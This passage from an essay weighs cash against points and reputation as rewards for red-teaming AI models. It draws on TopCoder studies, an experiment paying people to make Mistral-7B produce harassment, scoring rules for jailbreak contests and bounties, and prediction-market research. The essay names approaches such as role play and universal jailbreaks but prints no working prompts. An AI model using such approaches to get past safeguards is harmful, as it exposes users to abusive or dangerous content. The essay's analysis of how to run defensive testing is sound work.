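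*Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, 2011) tested the trade-off on TopCoder, a platform where programmers compete to solve problems. TopCoder divided entrants into virtual rooms of up to 20 people and gave every room the same three problems and 75 minutes. Some entrants never appeared, so the number of competitors varied between rooms for reasons unrelated to the problems. The researchers compared results across rooms, adjusting for competitors' skill. Their data covered 645 problems and 9,661 room-problem pairs.

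Each extra competitor lowered a room's average score by about 4.6 points, when the typical average was 283, but hardly changed the best score. The effect on the best score depended on the kind of problem. About half the problems belonged to a single branch of programming and had a standard method of solution. On these, each extra competitor lowered the best score by about 5.5 points. The others combined several branches, so it was harder to know which approach would work. On those, each extra competitor raised the best score by about 2 points, though the average still fell. The difference between the two kinds of problem is statistically reliable, but the gain on the mixed ones is small.

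Finding a new way past a model's defences is more like the mixed problems and favours open entry, since nobody knows in advance which approach will work. A task with a known method, such as checking whether last year's attacks still succeed, better suits a few people who each have a good chance of being paid.

The most skilled people may respond to rivals by working harder. *Performance responses to competition across skill levels in rank-order tournaments* (Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti, 2015) studied 2,775 contestants in 755 TopCoder contests with cash prizes. Most did worse as the number of competitors grew, but the very best did better. The researchers explain that an average contestant loses most of their hope of winning when the field grows, while a top contestant is still the favourite and has a reason to work a little harder to stay ahead. *Incentives in Contests with Heterogeneous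 Solvers* corrects an earlier model by Terwiesch and Xu, which had concluded that every contestant would reduce their effort. An open red-teaming contest might therefore discourage most entrants and still get more effort from the two or three people most likely to break the model.

However, TopCoder's rooms almost always held between 15 and 20 people, and nobody could work for longer than 75 minutes, so effort there meant concentrating harder rather than working more hours. In a month-long red-teaming contest, people discouraged by the number of competitors can leave. If a flaw takes at least 30 hours to find, 1,000 people who each stop after five hours will not find it, and adding another 1,000 who do the same won't help. The benefit of a crowd also depends on its members trying different things, since a hundred people who copy the same popular prompt have made only one distinct attempt.

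### When enjoyment and reputation can replace cash

The condition that makes real stakes look essential doesn't require *V* to be large. Karim Lakhani, a co-author of both TopCoder studies, told Xconomy (2009) that to an economist, prize contests shouldn't really work, because most competitors spend more than they can win back. He said they work because people also care about status, testing themselves against others and having fun.

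TopCoder offers some evidence that people will compete seriously without cash prizes, at least in short contests. Only about a third of its algorithm contests had cash prizes, and its executives told Boudreau and colleagues that they saw little difference in performance between those and the rest. In the contests without prizes, extra competitors lowered the average score by about as much as they did overall, which suggests that people were competing for something they valued. They may have wanted standing or work, since companies such as Google and Microsoft encouraged some applicants to get a TopCoder rating. But 75 minutes of a $100-an-hour programmer's time is worth only $125. An enjoyable evening and a better rating can easily be worth that much, but they would have to be worth $4,000 to make up for a 40-hour attack.

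In the illustrative case, a $20,000 prize, *e* = $60 and reputation worth *B* = $60,000 just meet the condition. That value of *B* is plausible if winning reliably leads to a job that pays $50,000 a year more than the tester's present one, but it is far too high for an engineer who already has such a job. With no reputation to gain, that engineer would have to value the enjoyment at $90 an hour to accept the same prize.

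Enjoyment and reputation are most likely to be enough for short attacks on chatbots, where the replies vary, each attempt takes seconds and testers can show the results to friends. They may also be enough to motivate people to try to be the first to break a famous new model. That can take much longer, but whoever succeeds gets public credit, and someone who enjoys being refused may not mind the hours.

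Points and reputation are less likely to be enough for attacks on agents, which can require hours of technical preparation before the first interesting reply. The same is true of useful but dull work that earns little fame, such as testing one weakness across dozens of slightly different settings or writing up a flaw so that a developer can reproduce it.

Reputation is harder to earn when the work is secret. Someone who finds a reliable way to extract instructions for a biological weapon shouldn't publish it, and the developer will probably require them to keep it confidential. The puzzle may be as absorbing as any other, but the winner can't show anyone how they solved it. Unless the developer is willing to vouch for them to future employers, *B* is close to zero and the cash prize has to make up the difference.

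## The case that recruitment and scoring matter more than the kind of reward

The calculations in the previous section took a tester's chance of success, *p*, as given. But *p* varies enormously between people, and no reward can raise it much for someone who doesn't know how to attack a model. If 100 casual entrants each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of breaking a well-defended model, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 1%. If a generous prize made each of them ten times as likely to succeed, that chance would rise to just under 10%. If three specialists with a 1 in 10 chance each took part instead, it would be 27%.

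Scoring matters for a similar reason. A leaderboard and a prize pool can use the same score, and if that score counts the wrong thing, a bigger prize encourages more of it. In *Using Market Design to Improve Red Teaming of Generative AI Models*, Rehse, Valet and Walter (2024) argued that red teaming needs a well-defined goal, with incentives and coordination designed to suit it, and then tested one such design.

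### Paying for novelty

People who attack the same model separately tend to try the same things. An obvious remedy is to pay more for findings that nobody else has made. Rehse, Valet and Walter tested this in two experiments, reported in a draft paper, *Testing Novelty Incentives in Human Red Teaming* (2025). They preregistered both, recording their predictions and planned analysis in advance.

Researchers recruited 521 people in April 2025 and 554 in July through Prolific, a website that offers people paid studies. All lived in the United States and had said they were willing to see harmful content. After a five-question test on the instructions, each person held three chats with Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small model with weak safeguards, and tried to make it produce harassing replies. The typical participant took a little over half an hour. Pay averaged £6.41 an hour in April and £9.79 in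 July.

Software immediately gave every reply two scores. OpenAI's moderation tool rated how harassing the reply was, from 0 to 1. The novelty score measured how far the reply's meaning was from that of the most similar reply anyone in the same group had obtained in another chat. The researchers multiplied the two scores to get novelty-weighted harassment, which is high only if a reply is both harassing and unlike the group's replies in other chats.

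They then randomly assigned people to be paid for harassment alone or for both harassment and novelty. Everyone received a fixed payment plus a bonus for the best reply in each chat. In the table, *b* is the fixed amount multiplied by the scores to get the bonus, and the last column shows the bonus for a reply with a harassment score of 0.6 and a novelty score of 0.4.

| Group | Bonus per chat | Example |
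|---|---|---|
| Harassment only, both experiments | *b* × harassment | 0.60*b* |
| Harassment and novelty, April | *b* × harassment × novelty (scaled 0 to 1) | 0.24*b* |
| Harassment and novelty, July | *b* × harassment × novelty (scaled 1 to 2) | 0.84*b* |

The experiment was repeated in order to change the scale. In April, the novelty group could never earn more than the other group for an equally harassing reply, so low pay might have explained a poor result. The July scale ensured that the novelty group would never earn less for such a reply.

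The researchers predicted that the novelty group would score higher on novelty-weighted harassment, but it scored lower both times. The averages below come from a later version of the study, a chapter in Walter's (2026) doctoral dissertation, *Safe and Effective Human-AI Systems*. Novelty is on the 0 to 1 scale throughout.

| Average | April, harassment only | April, with novelty | July, harassment only | July, with novelty |
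|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty-weighted harassment | 0.092 | 0.072 | 0.097 | 0.079 |
| Harassment | 0.222 | 0.160 | 0.241 | 0.187 |
| Novelty | 0.370 | 0.374 | 0.354 | 0.358 |
| Messages per chat | 9.29 | 8.47 | 9.72 | 9.54 |
| Words per chat | 130 | 111 | 136 | 150 |

Paying for novelty produced almost no extra novelty and reduced harassment by about a quarter. The harassment-only group also had the higher combined score in both April and July. If the bonus rule had made no difference, a lead that large would have occurred by chance about 2.5% of the time in April and 3.7% in July. However, those figures come from one-sided tests, in the opposite direction to the one the researchers had predicted. Two-sided tests give p-values of 0.050 and 0.074, which is only moderate evidence. The evidence that harassment fell is stronger, with p-values of 0.005 and 0.016 on the same kind of test.

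Rehse and colleagues think that people struggled to pursue two goals at once. The same kinds of attack generally produced less harassment in the novelty group, which fits that explanation. The novelty score was also a poor guide, because people could see from it that a reply was unoriginal but not where else to look.

Lack of effort is a less likely explanation. The 2025 draft reported no significant difference in the number of messages sent in either experiment. Walter revises this for April, when the harassment-only group sent about 10% more messages per chat (p = 0.023), though that test treats each person's three chats as independent, which makes a small p-value more likely. In July the two groups sent almost the same number, and the novelty group did worse despite better pay.

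Comparing the April and July novelty groups gives a rough idea of the effect of higher pay. For a reply of typical novelty, the July formula paid more than three times as much as the April one. Words per chat were 35% higher in July for the novelty group, compared with 5% for the harassment-only groups, whose formula had not changed. Harassment scores were 0.027 higher in July for the novelty group and 0.019 higher for the harassment-only groups. The higher pay seems to have led to more typing but very little more harassment. These were different people recruited three months apart, so this comparison is much weaker than the randomised ones.

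### What the experiments leave open

Every group in both experiments earned money, so neither experiment compared points with cash. The results show that the choice of score can affect what people find, but not that it matters more than the kind of reward. To compare the two effects, an organiser would need at least four groups, with each of the two scores rewarded in cash for one group and in points for another.

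The participants were also online-panel workers, who may respond to rewards differently from hobbyists or security professionals. Half an hour with a weakly defended model falls well short of serious effort as defined here. The draft is also inconsistent about how many people took part, reporting 521 and 554 recruits when describing the experiments but "over 200 participants" in the introduction and conclusion. Walter gives a total of 1,075, the sum of the first two figures, and analyses exactly three chats per participant.

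Walter concludes that recruiting skilled people matters more than designing incentives. The main evidence is that the top half of participants produced nearly all the novelty-weighted harassment. But the researchers sorted people by their bonuses, which depended on the harassment they produced, so the top half was bound to have produced more. It would be fairer to sort people by their first chat and compare how they did in the other two.

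The approaches people tried are better evidence that skill mattered. The most common ones included sending the model hate speech or insults, perhaps because people expected abuse to provoke abuse. In April, the three most common approaches earned average harassment scores between 0.19 and 0.35, while two less common and less direct approaches, one of them role play, averaged between 0.44 and 0.58. An organiser might therefore gain more from ten minutes of teaching than from a bigger bonus. However, the researchers recommend training but did not test it, and people who chose the higher-scoring approaches may have been more skilled in other ways too.

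### What different scores reward

A hypothetical contest has six models and five target behaviours, which makes 30 pairings. Each pairing that a tester breaks earns ten points. Ana finds one wording that works on 24 pairings. Ben spends the month on the strongest model and finds three unrelated ways past its safeguards, each of which works for one behaviour. Chloe breaks two pairings with a single method and then shortens her prompt to nine words.

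| Tester | Pairings broken | First break | Shortest working prompt | Separate weaknesses found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 24 | Day 1 | 80 words | 1 |
| Ben | 3 | Day 9 | 300 words | 3 |
| Chloe | 2 | Day 4 | 9 words | 1 |

A leaderboard that counts breaks gives Ana 240 points and Ben 30, although the developer of the strongest model would probably learn more from Ben. Ana has good reason to spend the rest of the month trying her wording on the six remaining pairings, because each break earns as many points as a new discovery. Ben's low score also gives others a reason not to work as he did. The tester mentioned earlier with 63 nearly identical attacks was responding sensibly to this kind of scoring.

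Repetition has some value, since a developer wants to know how widely an attack works. An organiser could award points for each weakness only once, which would give Ana 10 points and Ben 30, and then run Ana's wording against the other pairings automatically. But somebody has to decide whether two attacks exploit the same weakness, and an automated judge that only checks whether a reply breaks the rules can't do that.

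Rewarding speed would also put Ana first. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000, later raised to $50,000, for the first universal jailbreak to get answers to all five of its biological safety questions. A prize for being first gives testers a reason to report a flaw immediately instead of saving it for another contest. But it also favours familiar methods that work quickly. Once somebody has won, the others have little financial reason to continue, even though a second jailbreak that worked in a completely different way could be just as useful to the developer. OpenAI said it might make smaller awards for partial success, which gives slower testers some reason to carry on, though they can't know the amount in advance.

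Chloe would win a prize for the shortest prompt, like the $250 one Gray Swan proposed for its DEF CON event. A short attack can help a developer see which words matter, and an attacker can fit it into a small space such as the title of a calendar invitation. But after the first success, most of the work is editing. Cutting a prompt from 80 words to nine may take many hours without exposing another weakness. Rewarding short prompts also discourages attacks that need a long conversation or an elaborate document, which may be the ones most likely to work on a strong model.

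Ben does best only if the score rewards the kind of novelty he has found. The novelty score that Rehse and colleagues used compared the meaning of the model's replies rather than the methods that produced them. Ana could therefore have scored well by using her one wording to get insults about different targets, while Ben's three methods could have scored badly if they all produced much the same insult. In the April experiment, Walter found that average novelty was between 0.33 and 0.43 whichever approach people took, so the score barely distinguished between approaches.

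A minimum standard might help, because a strange but harmless reply is useless to a developer. Among replies with a harassment score of at least 0.5, the novelty group's were more novel than the other group's in both experiments. But this comparison leaves out everyone's failures, and the novelty group had more replies with almost no harassment, so the people whose replies remained in each group may have differed in skill.

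All these distortions can arise with points as well as cash. An unpaid tester who cares about rank has the same reason as a paid one to repeat an attack that works. Someone who doesn't care about rank can ignore a bad score and explore whatever interests them, which is one advantage of attracting people who attack models for fun.

### How Gray Swan finds and keeps testers

Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that in the company's first contest, in September 2024, clever testers could usually break even the best-defended models within about a day. He believes the move to agents has since reduced the number of capable testers.

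The community's stable size doesn't contradict him, because the count comes from Gray Swan's Discord channel, and people who lose interest often don't leave a channel. Fredrikson also said that keeping the community engaged had taken a lot of work. "If we hadn't, it definitely would be shrinking," he said. He was promoting a relaunch at the time, but his remark still counts against the idea that a leaderboard alone will sustain a community. Gray Swan had also offered prize money, so cash hadn't removed the need for that work either.

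By October 2025, the top 15 testers on the Arena, Gray Swan's contest site, had won about $109,000 out of a total of just over $350,000. The site ranked testers by their winnings and was advertised with the words "Break AI. Win Prizes. Get Discovered." Prizes that favour the best performers exaggerate differences in skill, so the top 15 may not have found almost a third of the flaws. But their share of the money suggests that losing a dozen regulars could hurt Gray Swan more than losing a thousand occasional visitors.

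Gray Swan's Arena, relaunched in October 2026, includes a path for newcomers. According to Kahn, it has beginner challenges that stay open between major contests and training certificates that people can use to show their skills. Gray Swan can also invite top performers into a group that works on real-world testing engagements. It had previously hired contestants as contractors and employees, so this path probably leads to paid work for some. Gray Swan also runs private contests for AI developers, in which vetted testers sign non-disclosure agreements and sometimes attack models that lack the usual safeguards.

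On this path, points help Gray Swan discover who is good at red teaming, which a CV may not reveal, as the Melbourne lawyer's success showed. Points only have to hold a talented beginner's attention until Gray Swan notices them. Paid work can then motivate longer efforts, such as spending a month on a hard model. But this path will select for whatever the leaderboard counts. If it counts breaks, Gray Swan will invite more people like Ana and may never notice Ben.

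Training could also enlarge the pool. Fredrikson thought that an undergraduate, even one from a non-technical field, could probably go from no experience to "pretty competent" without years of practice. If so, some of the shortage comes from a lack of teaching, and an organiser with $50,000 might do better to spend part of it on lessons than all of it on prizes. But competence may not be enough to break the best-defended models.

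The main objection to this view is that the reward affects who takes part. If the three specialists in the opening example would come for $50,000 but not for a badge, an organiser who wants them has to offer cash, and the argument becomes another case for real stakes. Hiring people directly is another way to recruit them, but a salary is also a real stake. The view is most convincing when the same people would take part for either cash or points, as they might in a short contest on a famous new model. The organiser would then probably gain more from fixing a bad scoring system than from replacing points with cash.

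### OpenAI's loyalty tiers

Some rewards combine rank with cash. In November 2026, OpenAI added a five-tier loyalty programme to its security bounty, with larger bonuses at higher tiers, according to Pogorelec. It also introduced a multiplier for high-quality reports and separate bonus pools for short campaigns on newly launched features. Bonuses can add up to 72% to a base payment of $100,000 for an exceptional critical finding.

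Hunters earn a tier through past work, as they would a place on a leaderboard, but a tier also raises their pay for the next flaw. This gives them a reason to stay, since a top-tier hunter who moves to another company's bounty loses the larger bonus and has to learn an unfamiliar system. The tiers do less to attract newcomers, who earn less than an established hunter for an equally good report of the same flaw. They may therefore help OpenAI more with keeping skilled hunters than with finding them.

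The other bonuses change what the bounty rewards. OpenAI pays more for a good report because a reliable demonstration isolates the bug and shows its effects, which helps engineers fix it. The campaign pools direct hunters towards features that few people have tested. Both bonuses are paid in cash, but they serve the purpose that supporters of this view assign to scoring.

These changes apply to flaws in OpenAI's software. Since March, the company has run a separate bounty for misuse and safety risks that don't count as security vulnerabilities (OpenAI, 2026). It also recruits testers directly. The day before Pogorelec's report, OpenAI announced that researchers from the security company Cathedral would use its models to look for weaknesses alongside its staff.

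The loyalty programme is only a month old, so it is too early to know whether it keeps good hunters. That will depend largely on how OpenAI promotes them. If it promotes people for the number of valid reports, it will favour those who find many minor bugs over someone who spends half a year on one serious flaw.

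## Play money against real money in prediction markets

For more than 20 years, researchers have compared play money with real money in prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. If a contract pays 100 when a team wins and nothing when it loses, a price of 65 implies that traders collectively give the team about a 65% chance. Several studies have tested play-money and real-money markets on the same events. The result of each event is public, so a forecaster's accuracy is much easier to measure than a red teamer's effort.

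### How each kind of market rewards accuracy

Suppose a contract pays 100 if an event happens, and it costs 60 when the true chance of the event is 70%. A buyer gets back 70 on average, a return of about 17%, whether the market uses cash or play money. The two kinds of market differ in what the profit is worth to traders and in how traders got the money they trade with.

Cash gives people more reason to look for information than play money does. To a trader with $10,000 to invest, knowing that the true chance is 70% is worth about $1,700, which would pay for some research. A play-money trader who makes the same discovery gets a bigger balance and perhaps a higher rank. *Prediction Markets* (Servan-Schreiber, Wolfers and colleagues, 2004) gives the large number of analysts on Wall Street as an example of what cash incentives can produce.

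But cash also gives rich traders more influence. A common simplification treats the price as the average of traders' beliefs, weighted by the money each commits. Suppose a good forecaster puts the chance of an event at 80% and a poor one puts it at 40%. If the good forecaster has $100 to trade and the poor one has $900, the price implies a 44% chance. If they instead started with equal amounts of play money and the good forecaster now has nine times as much as the poor one, the price implies a 76% chance. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues argued that this advantage of play money might make up for the weaker motive to search for information. They wrote that play-money traders can get rich only by forecasting well, whereas real-money traders may have inherited their cash or earned it through other skills.

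Big buyers move prices in cash markets. The Wall Street Journal's *Political Exchange* (2008) reported that bursts of buying on the exchange Intrade repeatedly pushed up the price of a John McCain presidency in autumn 2008, once from 42 to 47. His price in the important swing states did not rise with it, and he lost. In 2024, one trader reportedly spent more than $30 million backing Donald Trump on Polymarket, an offshore exchange that uses cryptocurrency. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (Crane and Strumpf, 2026) found that Trump's average price was 2.4 points higher on Polymarket than on Kalshi, a regulated American exchange, but did not estimate how much of the gap was due to that trader. Trump won, so the higher price was the better forecast.

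Even in a cash market, wealthier traders may be better informed. *Why prediction markets work* (Siemroth, 2014) points out that a trader with more to invest gains more from good information and so has more reason to look for it. In the example above, the knowledge worth $1,700 to someone with $10,000 is worth less than $2 to someone with $10. Cash markets can also shift influence towards skilled traders. On Kalshi in 2024, people who made more than 5,000 trades accounted for 79% of the volume and had the highest returns, while those who traded only once had the lowest.

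Play wealth isn't always earned by forecasting well. Manifold, a large play-money site, sold its currency at 100 units to the dollar when *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (2025) ran its experiment there, so a poor forecaster could buy influence. Users can't turn the currency back into cash, although *Learning Social Influence with Unobserved Attention* (2026) notes that they can donate it to charity. Some sites also give new play money to players who have lost most of theirs, which keeps poor forecasters in the market.

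If only the few richest players win prizes, a player far behind has reason to gamble on long shots instead of trading on what they believe. Hypermind (2026), a play-money market that has operated since 2014, avoids this by sharing its prizes among the best traders in proportion to their profits. It gives everyone the same starting balance and never tops it up.

### The 2003–04 football season

The best-known comparison began with a bet between Emile Servan-Schreiber, who ran the play-money market NewsFutures, and the economist Justin Wolfers, who believed that traders needed to risk real money. Servan-Schreiber (2026) recalls in *Prediction markets can work without money on the line* that they staked a bottle of French wine against a Californian one. They compared NewsFutures with TradeSports, a betting exchange based in Ireland whose customers were mainly American.

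The study compared prices on the two sites for the same 208 professional American football games over 14 weeks. For each game, software recorded the last price on each site before noon on game day, usually several hours before kick-off. Traders did not know that prices were being recorded. About 100 people traded each game on NewsFutures. The number on TradeSports, where an average of $7,530 changed hands per game, was unknown. The researchers thought the two crowds were roughly similar in size, so the amount of trading was probably comparable.

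The researchers also entered both sets of prices in ProbabilityFootball, a free contest in which 1,947 people gave a probability for each game. A forecaster who gave the losing team a probability of *q* scored

100 − 400*q*²

Someone who gave the winner a 90% chance gained 96 points, and someone who gave the loser 90% lost 224. A forecast of 50% always scored zero. Under this rule, a forecaster's best strategy is to state the probability they actually believe.

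| Measure | Average of contestants' forecasts | TradeSports (cash) | NewsFutures (play money) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean probability given to the loser (lower is better) | 0.443 | 0.439 | 0.436 |
| The same, as a root mean square (lower is better) | 0.476 | 0.468 | 0.467 |
| Contest points per game (higher is better) | 9.32 | 12.41 | 12.43 |
| Mean logarithm of the probability given to the winner (closer to zero is better) | −0.649 | −0.631 | −0.631 |

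After 14 weeks, NewsFutures was 11th in the contest and TradeSports was 12th. By the end of the 21-week season, NewsFutures had risen to sixth and TradeSports to eighth, and Wolfers paid what he owed.

The play-money and real-money markets differed in accuracy by less than 0.02 points, and the study would probably have detected a difference of about three points a game. To test each gap in accuracy, the researchers randomly swapped the two sets of forecasts 10,000 times and counted how often the real gap was larger than the shuffled one. NewsFutures' lead of about three points a game over the average of contestants' forecasts was larger than 99% of the shuffled gaps.

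But football left little room for better incentives to improve forecasts. A perfect forecaster would have scored 100 points a game, and both markets scored about 12. Averaging the contestants' forecasts, with no trading, scored 9, three-quarters of the markets' score. Newspapers and television cover the sport heavily, and anyone can look up a bookmaker's odds. Traders on both markets could therefore start from a good public estimate, although they did not simply copy the same odds, since the two markets' prices differed by 3.4 points on average. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues acknowledged that public interest in football already motivated a lot of research.

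The richest NewsFutures players could also use their play money to bid for prizes worth a few hundred dollars at monthly auctions, and some had accumulated 20,000 times the initial allowance. The result is therefore evidence that people forecast well for status and a small chance of a prize, without risking their own money, but it doesn't show how well they would have forecast for a leaderboard alone.

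### Films, politics and other questions

*Statistical tests of real‐money versus play‐money prediction markets* (Rosenbloom and Notz, 2006) found that real-money markets were significantly more accurate than play-money markets on events outside sport. According to *Incentive and Accuracy Issues in Movie Prediction Markets* (Gruca, Berg and Cipriano, 2008), real-money markets did better at forecasting whether the Dow Jones share index would rise or fall each day, and on a small mixed group of events that included politics, golf and tennis. The two kinds of market did about equally well on baseball, basketball and hockey. Real-money markets may therefore be more accurate on everything except North American team sports.

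Rosenbloom and Notz suggested two explanations. The first is that anyone can make a decent forecast for team sports using bookmakers' odds, but on other subjects people with better information go where they can profit from it. The second is that losing traders in a cash market run out of money and leave, while those in a play-money market stay and keep distorting the price. Traders chose which kind of market to join, so the comparison can't separate the effect of better information from the effect of trying harder because money was at risk.

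Gruca, Berg and Cipriano tested the finding on 19 films released between 1998 and 2007. They compared forecasts from the Hollywood Stock Exchange, a play-money game with more than 1.5 million registered players, with forecasts from the Iowa Electronic Market, where people with a university affiliation could invest up to $500. Both forecasts came from prices on the night before a film opened. The error was the gap between forecast and actual takings, divided by the average of the two, so a forecast of $50 million for a film that took $100 million has an error of 0.67.

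The average error was 0.31 for play money and 0.41 for cash. A gap that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time, so it is weak evidence that play money did better and no evidence that cash did. The comparison was also inexact. The play-money price referred to a film's takings over 25 days and the cash price to its takings over 29. The crowds differed enormously in size, and the cash market traded ranges of takings, which the researchers had to convert into a single figure. Two films, *Tears of the Sun* and *The Fountain*, account for two-thirds of the total difference. Without them, the average error is 0.29 for play money and 0.33 for cash.

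For some of the films, the cash traders were all business students using $5 or $10 from the organisers, and Gruca and colleagues suspected that people take more risks with money they did not earn. Their film-by-film figures give little sign that this explains why the cash markets were less accurate, since the average error was about 0.1 higher for cash both in the films with only such students and in the rest. For the eight films marked as having only these students, the average errors were 0.26 for play money and 0.37 for cash. For the other 11, where at least some traders used their own money, they were 0.34 and 0.43.

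The same study tested whether play-money markets improve as good forecasters get richer. The Hollywood exchange, one of the largest such markets, showed no lasting improvement. Across more than 500 films, its average error in forecasting opening weekends was 0.37 in 1999, 0.30 in 2000, 0.33 in 2001 and 0.36 in 2002. The researchers suggested that new players had offset the growing influence of the best ones, because registered traders rose from 350,000 in 1999 to more than a million by May 2003, and each newcomer received two million units to spend. Films may also have been harder to predict in some years than in others.

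In *Real-money vs. play-money forecasting accuracy in online prediction markets*, Diemer and Poblete Lavanchy (2010) analysed 44,169 trades on iPredict, a New Zealand exchange that offered both cash and play-money contracts, so they did not have to compare different sites. Across all trades, play money was slightly more accurate, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. Among contracts on the same events, cash was significantly more accurate. The most likely reason for the reversal is that the play-money contracts were on easier questions overall, which would have hidden the advantage of cash.

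This is the strongest result in favour of cash, because the questions and the site were the same. But iPredict accounts with only five or ten dollars in them were common, according to the NZ Initiative's *Kalshi's billion-dollar rise shows what iPredict couldn't achieve in NZ*. The possible profit on $10 is too small to justify a week of research, so the stake may instead have made people trade more carefully, or kept out those who had no idea. Diemer and Poblete Lavanchy also found that accuracy was related to order volume, so some of the advantage may have come from differences in order volume.

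*Incentives in prediction markets* (Wolk and Peeters, 2012) followed prices in four markets on the 2008 US presidential election to see whether cash and play-money prices for the same contract moved together over time. For a substantial share of contracts they did not, even though one trader was working to keep the two markets aligned. Prices that stay apart can't both be the best estimate, but this result doesn't show which was better. An earlier version, *The role of monetary incentives in prediction markets*, reported that prices were more likely to move together when there was more trading. Play-money prices may therefore respond to news much as cash prices do when trading is busy, but less reliably when it is light.

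### Scores from 2025 and 2026

Recent comparisons mostly use the Brier score, the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% for something that happens scores 0.04, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

*Calibration City*, by a programmer known as wasabipesto, provides the most closely matched comparison of cash and cashless platforms. The programmer's site, Brier.fyi, links equivalent questions on different platforms and grades the platforms against one another. By mid-2025 it had linked 931 markets on Kalshi, Polymarket, Manifold and Metaculus, a site where people state probabilities instead of trading. Kalshi led overall, but only by a few percent. Kalshi and Polymarket, the two cash exchanges, did well on sport, and Metaculus was best on science. Manifold,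 which uses play money, ranked low, and one of the project's donors complained about its ranking.

In July 2026, Hypermind used data from the same site to compare its record with those of Kalshi and Polymarket. *Predictive Performance on Metaculus vs. Manifold Markets*, an earlier analysis by a Metaculus employee, covered 64 questions that appeared on both Metaculus and Manifold.

| Comparison | Cash | No cash staked | Same questions? |
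|---|---|---|---|
| US presidential race, October to November 2024 | Polymarket 0.166, Kalshi 0.185, PredictIt 0.219 | None | Yes |
| Hypermind's analysis, adjusted for topic | Kalshi 0.151, Polymarket 0.155 | Hypermind 0.119 | No |
| 64 questions on two platforms | None | Metaculus 0.084, Manifold 0.107 | Yes |

Scores in different rows can't be compared, because the questions were not equally hard. Neither Metaculus nor Manifold offered cash for correct forecasts, but Metaculus beat Manifold on 48 of the 64 questions, so who takes part and how a platform combines their views can matter a good deal.

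Hypermind's lead is less impressive than it looks, because its score averages each market's whole life, while the figures for Kalshi and Polymarket come from the midpoint of each market. The adjustment for topic also matters, since Kalshi scored 0.199 and Polymarket 0.165 before it. Hypermind concluded only that all three were in the same range. Servan-Schreiber, who runs Hypermind, also reports that its prices were 16% to 17% better than those of two cash markets on four political events of 2016 and 2017, including the Brexit vote and Trump's election. He chose those events because they were surprises, which favours whichever market was least confident in the expected result.

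The 2024 figures, from Crane and Strumpf, bear on how much money traders need at stake. PredictIt limits each trader to $850 per contract, and it scored worse than the exchanges without such a cap. But this was a single election, and the ranking depended on who won. PredictIt's average price for Trump was 53 and Polymarket's was nearly 60, so Polymarket scored better when Trump won, and PredictIt would have scored better had Kamala Harris won. In the two swing states that both PredictIt and Kalshi covered, their scores were close (0.193 and 0.182), and in two Senate races they were almost identical.

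Clinton and Huang (2025), in *Prediction Markets?*, found the opposite order in more than 2,500 markets from the last five weeks of the same campaign. On PredictIt, 93% of markets predicted the outcome better than chance, compared with 78% on Kalshi and 67% on Polymarket. Each exchange chose which questions to list, so PredictIt's higher percentage may reflect easier questions. The iPredict comparison has the same problem, so any comparison that doesn't match questions deserves little weight.

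In the races for the House of Representatives, Kalshi's cash market attracted little money and forecast poorly. Kalshi opened contracts on 24 districts six days before the election, and they drew $236,000, an average of less than $10,000 each. Its prices scored 0.241, hardly better than always saying 50%, while a free statistical model by the website FiveThirtyEight scored 0.192. A trader who followed the model would have made 58 cents per dollar staked, before fees, but few people took the opportunity. Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything* (2026) reports that about 90% of Kalshi's trading volume in 2026 is on sport. Offering cash on a question therefore doesn't guarantee that anyone will work on it.

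### How much applies to red teaming

The average of many forecasts can be accurate even if none of the individual forecasts is. If 100 people each misjudge a probability by about 15 percentage points, and their mistakes are unrelated, the average of their forecasts will typically be wrong by only about 1.5 percentage points. In the football contest, the average of contestants' forecasts finished 39th, ahead of about 98% of the contestants. Pooling attempts doesn't help in the same way in red teaming, because combining failed attacks doesn't produce a working one, and a developer learns about a flaw only if at least one person finds it. Points might therefore attract a crowd that forecasts well but fail to attract the one person who could break a model.

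The contrast is weaker for markets in which a few heavy traders set the price, as they did on Kalshi in 2024, because those markets also depend on a small skilled group. But heavy traders need casual ones to take the other side of their profitable trades. A casual entrant in a red-teaming contest doesn't help an expert, and may take part of the prize pool by finding an easy break.

A play-money trader who makes a bad forecast loses wealth and influence, so they have something at stake even without cash. In most red-teaming contests, though, attackers lose no points for a failed attempt, so someone who breaks a model once in a thousand tries ranks the same as someone who does it once in ten.

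An organiser could copy play money by giving testers a limited number of tokens and deducting one for each attempt. That would discourage serious effort as well as thoughtless attempts. A wrong forecast makes a market's price less accurate, whereas a failed attack does no harm and is often a necessary step towards one that works. With 200 tokens, a typical team would have run out long before beating the hardest defence in Microsoft's email contest. Deducting tokens for invalid reports would make more sense, since each one takes up a reviewer's time.

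Forecasting and red teaming differ most in where the information comes from. A football forecaster can read the injury news and check the odds in ten minutes. By the effort condition set out earlier, a task that short with a good chance of success needs very little reward. Hypermind has paid out €72,000 over 12 years for forecasts on 1,141 questions, or about €63 per question, shared among all the winners. That is enough to keep people forecasting, but it doesn't show what would persuade someone to spend 40 hours on an attack that will probably fail.

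Even some impressive forecasts on specialist subjects relied on knowledge people already had. Before the Covid-19 pandemic, Johns Hopkins University recruited 500 public-health professionals to join Hypermind's best forecasters in predicting disease outbreaks, with a total prize budget of a few thousand dollars. According to Servan-Schreiber, the project's leader later told Congress that the group typically called outcomes about three weeks ahead. The professionals had learned about epidemics in their paid jobs and only had to share their judgement. An experienced red teamer can share known techniques just as easily, but has to do new work to find a new exploit.

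Questions that depend on scarce information are therefore the closest parallel to red teaming, and the evidence on them leans towards cash. Rosenbloom and Notz found an advantage for cash on events without ready-made odds, and iPredict's traders were more accurate with cash on identical events. The film study is weak evidence for the opposite view, but it also shows how much someone with rare knowledge could make in a cash market. The night before *Tears of the Sun* opened, traders were nearly certain that it would take more than $60 million. It took $41 million, and the contract for that outcome cost about three cents and paid a dollar. Someone who knew could have multiplied their money more than 30 times, at least on a small stake. But only people with a university affiliation could trade, which excluded anyone in the film industry who knew better.

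## What happened when bug bounties raised or removed their payments

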